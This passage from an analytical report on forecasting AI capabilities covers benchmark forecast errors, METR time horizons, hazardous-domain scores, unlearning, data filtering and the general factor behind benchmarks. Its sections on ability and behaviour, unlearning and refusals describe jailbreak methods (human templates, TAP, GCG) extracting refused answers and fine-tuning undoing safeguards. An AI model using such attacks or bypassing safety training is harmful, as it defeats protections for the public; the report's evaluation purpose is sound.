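| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Exceeded |

With low elicitation, the forecast dates for reaching 90% were January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 on Cybench. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, passed the RE-Bench milestone about a year before the forecast date. That was still inside the 95% interval, but the interval spanned almost eight years, so the result was likely to fall inside it.

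The other errors can be expressed as time. Each forecast has one point in January 2026 and another at the milestone, and a straight line between their logits gives the date when the forecast reaches the actual score. By this rough calculation, the Cybench forecast was about six months late and the RE-Bench forecast about 17 months late. For SWE-bench Verified, the low-elicitation forecast was about 13 months late and the high-elicitation forecast about three months early.

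### Why the forecasts missed

The forecast could have been wrong because capability grew faster than the trend, the effect of elicitation changed, or the relationship between capability and task performance differed from the fitted sigmoid.

There is good evidence for the first. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their forecasts to models from before the shift to reasoning models, and they warned that this shift could make progress faster than predicted. On the ECI, the frontier rose by about 12 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, that rise would have taken two years. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have predicted the level reached at the end of 2025 about a year too late, even with a perfect sigmoid. This is close to the delay in the low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench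 Verified and not far from the one for RE-Bench. The comparison is loose because Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated Elo, not the ECI.

Elicitation explains why the two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified missed in opposite directions. The forecasts were 33 points apart, but the actual scores, 77.8% with a minimal scaffold and 80.9% at best, differed by only 3 points. By then, strong models needed much less help from scaffolds on this benchmark. Wizwand lists scores from 77.8% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 with three different scaffolds, and from 68.4% to 76% for the somewhat weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same three.

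Pimpale and colleagues may also have made the high-elicitation forecast too steep by combining their own results from a simple scaffold with leaderboard results from much better ones. If the leaderboard results were mostly for newer models, the fitted slope would include some of the benefit of better scaffolds as well as the benefit of higher capability, and the forecast would project both into the future.

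Scaffolds still matter a great deal on some benchmarks. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with a scaffold built on Anthropic's Claude Code than with the benchmark's own scaffold, especially after the researchers corrected some grading errors. They then declared the benchmark solved. A forecaster using the scores from before the change of scaffold would have fitted a curve to numbers that badly understated what the model could do.

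The third source of error is the relationship between capability and the task. In 2025, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 71.7% to 80.9%, while the best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82%, increases of 0.5 and 2.1 logits. General capability was growing quickly that year, so a single factor can't easily explain why progress was so much slower on SWE-bench Verified.

Part of the explanation could be that the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified is below the 100% that Pimpale and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions have errors, and found that the models it had tested could together solve 87%. It doubted that errors alone had stopped scores at about 80%, and found the plateau slightly puzzling.

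The human forecasters made a similar mistake on Cybench, where their median forecast was 62%. Some of them didn't extrapolate past scores, and others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Neither reason applies to the fitted curve, but it did only slightly better. On RE-Bench, the human median was much closer to the result than the curve's forecast was.

Dividing the errors exactly would require Elo ratings for the models of late 2025 on the same scale as the original ratings. Putting those ratings into the fitted sigmoids would show how much of each error came from the capability trend. Linking the ECI to another agentic measure is closer to this kind of test, because it starts from a model's measured capability.

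### Capability and the length of tasks

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes human experts, then fits a sigmoid to each model's results, relating the chance of success to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. The model itself usually works for much less time than this.

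Ho and colleagues compared these horizons with the capability values C from their own scale. They fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. The line corresponds to

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They repeated the analysis with single benchmarks in place of the combined scale, C. Only 18 of their 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR, and the median R² for those was 0.62. Six had a higher R² than C, but each of those comparisons used at most 13 models, about half as many as the comparison with C. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97 with about ten models.

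SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than using the average horizon. This is surprising because it tests software repair, and many of METR's tasks also involve software. With the data available, the combined scale predicted METR's horizons better than this agentic benchmark did.

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which changed the measured horizons. The table compares the formula with the old and new measurements in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

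| Model | C | Formula | METR, old tasks | METR, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

Some of these models were probably used to fit the formula, so this is not an independent test. The formula predicts horizons well for the three OpenAI models over a roughly 50-fold range, but Claude Opus 4's horizon was at least twice as long as predicted, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 1.5 times as long. This is consistent with the residuals on SWE-bench Verified, which were positive for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The general factor seems to underestimate how well Claude models do on agentic tasks.

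Epoch AI now also publishes a version of the ECI for software engineering, calculated only from benchmarks in that field. A model that is unusually good at software scores higher on it than on the general ECI.

The formula converts the trend in capability into a trend in task length. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. The doubling time is

ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or about 4.1 months

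The interval for the capability trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, implies a doubling time between 3.4 and 5.0 months. For models released since 2023, METR measured a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) with its new tasks and 165 days (5.4 months) with its old ones. The trend implied by general capability is about as close to METR's measurements as they are to each other.

An error of 0.1 units in capability changes the predicted task horizon by 45%, and an error of 0.2 units roughly doubles or halves it. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data differed in capability by no more than 0.2 units, so the formula can't reliably rank their horizons.

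The relationship between the ECI and METR's time horizons may also change over time. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in time horizons sped up by 40% that October. If the logarithm of the horizon always rose in proportion to the ECI, both would have sped up by the same percentage at the same time. Both changes are hard to date precisely, so the mismatch may be partly noise.

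### Predictions for newer models

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict the time horizons of three new models. Mordi reported for AIgazine that the fit to earlier models had an R² of 0.92. The predictions can be compared with METR's later measurements, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists one for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Predicted from ECI | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | About 4 hours |
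| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours |

The prediction was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the shortest actual horizon of the three. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long as predicted, much like Claude Opus 4's in the earlier table. METR's change of tasks explains only a little of this gap, because the model's horizon on the old tasks was 4.8 hours.

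R² can be high despite such errors because METR's horizons range from a few minutes for GPT-4 to several hours for these models, which is more than six doublings. An error of one doubling is small on that scale, but it is enough to put the leading models in the wrong order. METR's own estimates are also very uncertain. Its 95% interval for GPT-5.2, 3.3 to 13.6 hours, includes the prediction.

Later OpenAI models show the same difficulty. The ECI rose by 3.5 points between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Epoch AI, a rise of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, GPT-5.4's horizon should have been about 60% longer than GPT-5.2's, or 9.6 hours. Metavert lists METR's estimate as 5.7 hours, slightly shorter than for GPT-5.2. The estimate's interval of 3.1 to 12.8 hours includes 9.6, and METR may not have tested the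 Pro versions, so this single comparison establishes little and doesn't refute the link.

Anthropic calculates a version of the ECI that also uses its internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026), a statistical consultant's analysis, reads the values off a published chart and relates them to METR's time horizons. The R² for the 50% horizon was above 0.99, much higher than for the public index, probably because the chart tracks Anthropic's own models, so differences between companies' specialities don't affect the fit. The fitted line predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, meaning that it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of that length.

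METR's tasks were too short to check the first prediction. The second prediction was 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours that includes the prediction. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's value was for the version it launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests.

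When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated that model's value from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. The values for the older models on its chart also shifted slightly. Refitting the line lowered the prediction for Claude Mythos Preview from 40.3 to 33.8 hours, and the prediction at 80% success from 5.5 to 4.6 hours, even though the model itself had not changed.

Checking such predictions has become harder as models have improved. METR's revised set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a human eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and relies on estimates for the other 26. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

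Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5 in Epoch AI's September table, 12.5 points more than GPT-5. If time horizon doubles with every 5 points, Claude Fable 5's should be almost six times as long as GPT-5's, or about 20 hours. METR's revised task set can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours, so it isn't a reliable test of this prediction.

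## How hazardous-domain scores move with general capability

Scores on written tests of hazardous knowledge follow general capability about as closely as scores on ordinary exams do. The clearest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who compared PC-1 for their 26 chat models with those models' scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. The questions cover facts close to dangerous knowledge, and experts removed any questions they considered sensitive.

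### The WMDP correlations

Ren and colleagues inverted the WMDP scale so that a higher number would mean greater safety on every benchmark, and they report correlations with PC-1 of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber. On the ordinary scale, where a higher score means more correct answers, the correlations are positive, and more capable models know more of the hazardous material.

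These are Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's rank on PC-1 and its rank on WMDP, and n is the number of models, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With 26 models, a correlation of 87.5% means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about 4 places, compared with about 11 if the rankings were unrelated.

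The 12 benchmarks that make up PC-1 correlate with it at 83% on average, ranging from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for the medical exam MedQA. The three WMDP subjects average 85%, although none of them were used to compute PC-1. Some of this correlation is expected, because PC-1 includes MedQA and MMLU, and MMLU has a section on virology.

In this sample, training compute correlated with WMDP scores just as well as PC-1 did, so a forecaster would have gained little by using the general factor instead. Among the models whose compute Ren and colleagues could estimate, compute's correlations with WMDP were 91.1% for biology, 83.0% for chemistry and 85.7% for cyber.

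### Ability and behaviour

Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, shows a very different pattern. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak on a set of 410 harmful or rule-breaking requests. A higher score means more attacks failed.

| Type of jailbreak | Correlation with PC-1 | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Templates written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
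| Prompts that another model writes and refines (TAP) | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Computed strings of text added to the request (GCG) | −28.4% | −9.2% |

More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, a correlation beyond about ±39% would occur by chance one time in twenty, so only the middle result is distinguishable from chance. A model's ability to answer a question depends heavily on its general capability, but how its developer trained it to behave has much more influence on whether it will give a user the answer.

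The line between ability and behaviour isn't always clear, since the same answers can look like a measure of capability or of something else depending on how they are scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which models read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or risky. The average of a model's success rates on safe and risky records correlates with MMLU at 0.66 to 0.82, depending on which organisation's models the analysis leaves out. The share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe correlates with MMLU at only 0.04 to 0.32.

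Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared this second score with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. The correlation was −0.64 for seven models and +0.02 for 18. Parallel analysis of five safety measures on those 18 models found no common factor, though 18 models are too few to rule one out.

### What the correlations leave open

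Ren and colleagues' sample covers a very wide range of models, which raises all the correlations. Eight of the 26 models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. A rank correlation ignores the distances between scores, so it can indicate which of two models probably scores higher, but it can't supply the slope of a sigmoid or predict the next model's score.

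WMDP measures knowledge. Li and colleagues, who made it, argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. Ren and colleagues go further, concluding that the potential for weaponisation "increases significantly" with capability. Their data support that conclusion for knowledge, which is only one of the things an attacker needs.

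A model can earn part of its WMDP score without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right.

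O'Brien and colleagues tested seven small open models in two formats. One showed the answer options as usual, and the other hid them and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. Hiding the options lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72% to 46% and the other models' scores by 16 to 26 points. The models' ranking hardly changed, with three pairs of neighbours swapping places. Changing the format would therefore barely affect a rank correlation, but it would badly distort a forecast of when models will pass a particular score.

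### Practical biology

Laboratory work depends on skills that people rarely write down, such as judging from an ambiguous image why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is meant to measure these skills. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes it as a test of troubleshooting whose questions draw on knowledge people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

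Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. SecureBio later measured 52.0% for an unreleased model, the highest it had recorded until then.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates VCT as much more informative about real biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. WMDP tests textbook knowledge. LAB-Bench covers general research skills, such as working with DNA sequences and reading figures. One of its parts, ProtocolQA, tests whether models can correct errors added to published laboratory procedures.

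Few usable pairs of scores are public for comparing VCT with the ECI. o3 has an ECI of 147, but the unreleased model has no public value, and one point can't determine a slope. Results from different reports are also hard to combine because VCT comes in several versions. SecureBio describes 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 279, of which 172 need images, and uses only the other 107. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses 101 text-only questions.

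That last report covers a model that Meta built for programming. It scored about as well as human experts on VCT and on a companion test about human pathogens, and no better than other open models. Expert-level virology skill can evidently come with general training, without anyone aiming for it. The emphasis on code may not have improved the model's biology, since other open models did at least as well, but one model is weak evidence.

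SecureBio's public dashboard now provides better data, with results from nine companies' models over more than three years, all produced with the same procedure. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated by the same method as the ECI. Plotting the two indices against each other would show how much of biological capability the general factor misses, but the dashboard's announcement doesn't include this comparison. A high correlation would need careful interpretation, because both indices rise as models improve.

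*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that written tests may also fail to predict what people can do in a laboratory. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, however, reports that SecureBio's team checked AI-written protocols in real laboratories and found that they worked. But a harmful project has many steps, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends testing AI agents on the separate steps of a pathway so that evaluators can estimate the chance of completing all of it. That chance can stay low while scores on the steps rise, and then climb quickly. If a project has five independent steps, an agent that succeeds at each one half the time completes the whole project 3% of the time. At 80% per step the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%.

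Uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, come closest to measuring the real concern. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* describes one that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, on planning and acquiring a biological weapon. The model gave novices meaningful help, but less than the fivefold improvement Anthropic had set as its threshold for significant risk. (A fivefold improvement is possible only if the unaided group scores 20% or less.) One trial of one model can't show how uplift changes with general capability. That would take a series of trials with the same tasks and similar participants.

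### Cyber skills over time

Evaluators have more data on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute measures cyber time horizons much as METR does. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured at an 80% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

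The institute's November estimate, a doubling every 8 months, implies that horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year. The February estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, implies 5.9-fold growth. Ho and colleagues' line relating general capability to METR's horizons implies a doubling every 4.1 months, or 7.6-fold growth. Someone who had used that figure for cyber in late 2025 would have come closer to the February estimate than the institute did in November. This comparison is made in hindsight, and METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, so the two measures overlap. Still, it suggests that a trend from many benchmarks can be steadier than one from a few specialised tests.

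Specialised indices can show where capability in one domain departs from the general trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a Cyber-ECI. Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the Cyber-ECI trend. Such a lead could come from a speciality in hacking or from a stronger model overall. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the general ECI trend when it came out, so leads of this size occur without any speciality. A speciality in cyber is better measured by how far a model's Cyber-ECI exceeds what its general ECI predicts.

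Benchmark saturation makes this comparison less clear. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The testing company Irregular released a harder benchmark in June, with tasks such as breaking into a restricted network.

No published study seems to have forecast a biology or chemistry score in advance from a general factor and then checked the result. The nearest case in cyber is Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for Cybench, which used Elo ratings and was 16 points too low.

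### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Correlations can't show whether general capability and hazardous knowledge have to rise together, since they might do so only because most developers train on similar text. Trying to change one while holding the other fixed is a much stronger test.

Li and colleagues did this with a method of unlearning, which means further training to remove knowledge from a finished model. Their method, RMU, works on the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers:

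1. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes the activations in one layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them larger, so that later layers can't make sense of them.
2. When the model reads ordinary text from Wikipedia, training holds the activations close to their original values.

The quantity that training minimises is the sum of two errors:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

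Here α is the weight given to preserving ordinary abilities. The hazardous text consisted of biology papers and documents about hacking. Li and colleagues didn't train on the WMDP questions themselves. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
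| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Random guessing scores 25% on all three tests. With scores corrected for guessing, the treatment reduced Yi's biology score from 67% to 8%, but its MMLU score only from 63% to 61%. Before correction, the treated Yi scored 30.7% in biology, while the untreated Zephyr scored 63.7%. A forecaster who knew only their MMLU scores would have expected Yi to know far more hazardous biology than Zephyr.

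The removal was not perfectly precise. It sharply lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security sections, but not on its college biology or computer science sections. A general factor built from many subjects would hardly change, because the two affected sections are a small part of it.

It is less clear whether unlearning removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the treated models' activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But RMU changes just three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues cite later work in which attackers undid existing safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, and found that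 it quickly stopped working after further training on harmless Wikipedia articles. The unlearning results therefore show that a developer can separate the measured score from general capability, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying ability has changed.

### Never teaching it

O'Brien and colleagues removed material on hazardous biology before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only how the text was filtered. The filter used 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. The strong version discarded every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. The weak version did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier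 and discarded only those that the classifier also labeled hazardous, about 5%.

| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The first column leaves out the 405 questions that models could guess from the options alone. Both filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when the options were hidden. With the options shown, their lead over chance was roughly half the unfiltered model's. Their general scores were almost the same as the unfiltered model's or slightly higher, and all three models used the same amount of training compute, so neither compute nor a general factor would have predicted the difference.

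O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 exam-style documents, because the filter may also have removed such text and left the filtered models less used to multiple-choice questions. Both models gained about two points on the biology questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens of the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps, and the models resisted relearning it far better than those with other safeguards. The test was stringent by the standards of earlier work, but 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of the original training data, and the researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could do more.

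The filtered models could still use information they were given, and did well on a new set of 1,000 hazardous-biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. An agent with web search might find such passages itself. Filtering therefore weakens the link between general capability and recall of hazardous facts, but has much less effect on the link between general capability and the use of hazardous documents in the prompt. A knowledge test without tools could make a filtered model look safer than it would be in use.

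How far this extends to stronger models is uncertain. The models in the study scored only about 45% on MMLU, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues list larger models as a subject for future work. They also note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but that none has said exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked. An outside forecaster therefore can't tell which models should fall below the curve.

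### Training towards the subject

If training a model on less text about a subject lowers its hazardous-domain score at a given level of general capability, training on more should raise it, but the evidence for this is thinner. Developers are moving towards specialisation, and according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Anthropic and OpenAI have both launched products built for the life sciences. NTI also reports meaningful gains on biology benchmarks by general models released in April, so a forecaster would still have to separate any effect of specialisation from general progress.

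O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite papers on hazardous biology so that the contents were false, then mixed the results into the training data. They expected this to lower the models' scores, but it often raised the scores of the filtered models. Their best guess is that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the answer options. A specialised model can apparently score higher on a written test than its general capability would predict, without having learned anything correct.

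### Refusals

A model that declines to answer usually gets no credit, so a refusal looks like ignorance. Li and colleagues avoided this problem on WMDP by recording which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, whatever it would have written. This method doesn't work for tests that require written answers or agentic tasks.

A model that refuses to answer can still have substantial hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues reworded one biology question and one cyber question so that Yi 34B refused to answer them. A GCG attack then extracted both answers in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, the model still produced gibberish when attacked for 2,500 steps. A test that counted only direct answers would have scored both versions zero on these questions.

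If a model could answer 60% of the questions on a test but refuses 30% of them regardless of difficulty, it will score 42%. An evaluator who sees 42% correct and 30% refused can conclude only that the model could answer between 42% and 72% of the questions. On a benchmark with the same slope as WeirdML, the drop from 60% to 42% equals about 9 points on the ECI, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent rate.

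Mathematics and coding benchmarks seldom provoke refusals, so refusals distort the hazardous score but have little effect on the general factor. The distortion may be largest for the strongest models. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons, and OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent. If evaluators test such models with the safeguards on, the fitted curve will flatten at the top, and a forecaster could mistake stricter refusals for slower progress. Testing a version without refusal training avoids this, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to get one.

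## Why benchmark scores rise and fall together

Benchmarks on different subjects rank AI models in much the same order. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was not much lower for pairs from different categories (0.68) than for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks (0.79). One paragraph of the analysis swaps these last two figures, but Epoch AI's summary post gives them as they appear here.

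Some of this agreement may come from overlap between the benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a single factor, and took it partly as a sign that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. But if the correlation falls only from 0.79 to 0.68 when the subject changes, similar subject matter can't explain much of the agreement.

There are three main explanations for the rest. Models may have one underlying ability that they use for every task. A common cause, such as model size or other improvements between releases, may raise many separate abilities together. Or developers may work on many largely unrelated skills at once, so that the scores rise together.

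The explanations overlap. A larger model could do better on everything because size increases one general ability, or because it lets the model learn many separate ones. The explanations differ most in what they imply about a skill that no developer is trying to improve. That skill should improve along with the rest if models have one underlying ability, but it may not if the general factor only reflects developers' efforts.

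### Model size

Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed to new entries in March 2025. The scores cover 4,395 models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. No language model had beaten the average human rater on these tests when researchers assembled them. The subtasks range from detecting sarcasm to identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces.

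Kearns ran PCA 19 times, leaving out a different subtask each time, and PC-1 never explained less than 73% of the variance. In one typical run, PC-1 followed an S-curve in the logarithm of the parameter count, with an R² of 0.528, even though PCA had no information about model size.

An R² of 0.528 also means that size leaves almost half of the variation in PC-1 unexplained. Kearns fitted an S-curve predicting each subtask's scores from model size, then measured how far each model scored above or below the curve. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for these differences, so models that were unusually good for their size on one subtask still tended to be unusually good on others.

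That remaining correlation doesn't prove that there is a single underlying ability. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Better data or more compute could raise all of a model's scores above the curve for its size.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns also built a statistical model that treats size and capability as separate things. Ordinary factor analysis leaves size out. Observational scaling laws extract their factors from the scores alone, and PCA makes no allowance for errors that affect only one benchmark. The structured capabilities model includes both size and benchmark-specific errors:

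capability = w × log(N) + deviation

transformed score = loadings · capabilities + error

N is the number of parameters, and w is how strongly a capability depends on size. The deviation is how much better or worse a model is than others of its size. Each subtask has its own error term, which covers problems such as confusing instructions. The transformed score is a rescaled version of

ln((score − c) / (1 − score))

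where c is the score that random guessing would earn. This is the logit with a correction for guessing. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, so Kearns fitted five capabilities.

To test the model, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. A regression fitted to the 80% of models that scored lowest on the missing subtask then used those capabilities to predict the scores of the top 20%. Kearns did the same with observational scaling laws, using five principal components, and with parameter count alone.

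| Method | Mean squared error, lowest 80% | Mean squared error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

(The errors are on the transformed scale, so they don't correspond to percentage points.)

The structured model had a lower error than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one subtask, which tests reasoning about a sequence of events. Without that subtask, the average errors on the top models would be 0.89 and 0.99.

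A model's scores on 18 subtasks predicted its score on the nineteenth with much smaller errors than its parameter count did. If those scores reflected only the model's size, parameter count would have predicted the nineteenth just as well. Kearns's own results therefore suggest that the shared variation includes a good deal besides size.

Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor "illusory". In ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, the largest factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. When Kearns kept the transformed scores but left size out, they explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

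All three factors rise with model size, but they start to rise at different points. The earliest is strongest on simple counting and parsing, the next on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the last on problems with many steps. This pattern could mean that size is a common cause that improves several abilities in turn, but Kearns cautions that the data can't establish cause and effect. The factors' names are also a matter of interpretation.

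All 19 subtasks consist of multiple-choice questions from one family of benchmarks, and all the models are open. The leaderboard's creators closed it because it did not test newer models' reasoning and agentic abilities. Size may matter less among the most advanced current models, which also differ in how much their developers trained them to reason and how long they reason before answering. Outsiders can rarely check whether it does, because the leading companies seldom publish parameter counts.

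### Release date

Release dates are public, so they can replace model size in this kind of analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The snapshot covered 421 configurations (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, including agentic tests and tests of professional work. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

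The first principal component (PC-1) explained 79.4% of the variance. Zhu then ran a factor analysis with three factors. The first factor correlated with release date with an R² of 0.505, close to the 0.528 that Kearns found for model size. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

This fall of 15 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24 points. Even so, the first factor remained by far the largest, as it did when Krakauer removed the date trend from an older and smaller set of models.

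A prediction test gives a better idea of how much the general factor adds to the date. Zhu hid one of the four benchmarks of professional or agentic work at a time and predicted its scores in several ways:

| Information used | R² on models left out of the fit |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.459 |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 0.808 |

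Release date and scale explained less than half of the variation in benchmark scores, while a simple average of a model's other scores explained more than three quarters. A model that scores well for its release date on some benchmarks usually does so on others too.

Three factors predicted the four work benchmarks slightly better than the average did. They also helped to predict seven of the other eight benchmarks, although the advantage disappeared with a different type of prediction method. Parallel analysis of the same data had found only one factor. With 96 configurations, a second factor needed an eigenvalue of 1.57 to pass, but its eigenvalue was 0.91. A factor can evidently be too weak to pass this test and still improve forecasts.

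Removing the date trend also removes real progress, because later models have better data, better algorithms and more training. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another of Zhu's papers, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. This correlation would appear if a single ability were improving, or if developers were improving many separate abilities on the same schedule.

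### Claude's profile

What remains after the general factor is removed gives some clues about developers' choices. In the PCA that Epoch AI published in late 2025, the second component was only borderline significant by parallel analysis. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
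| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
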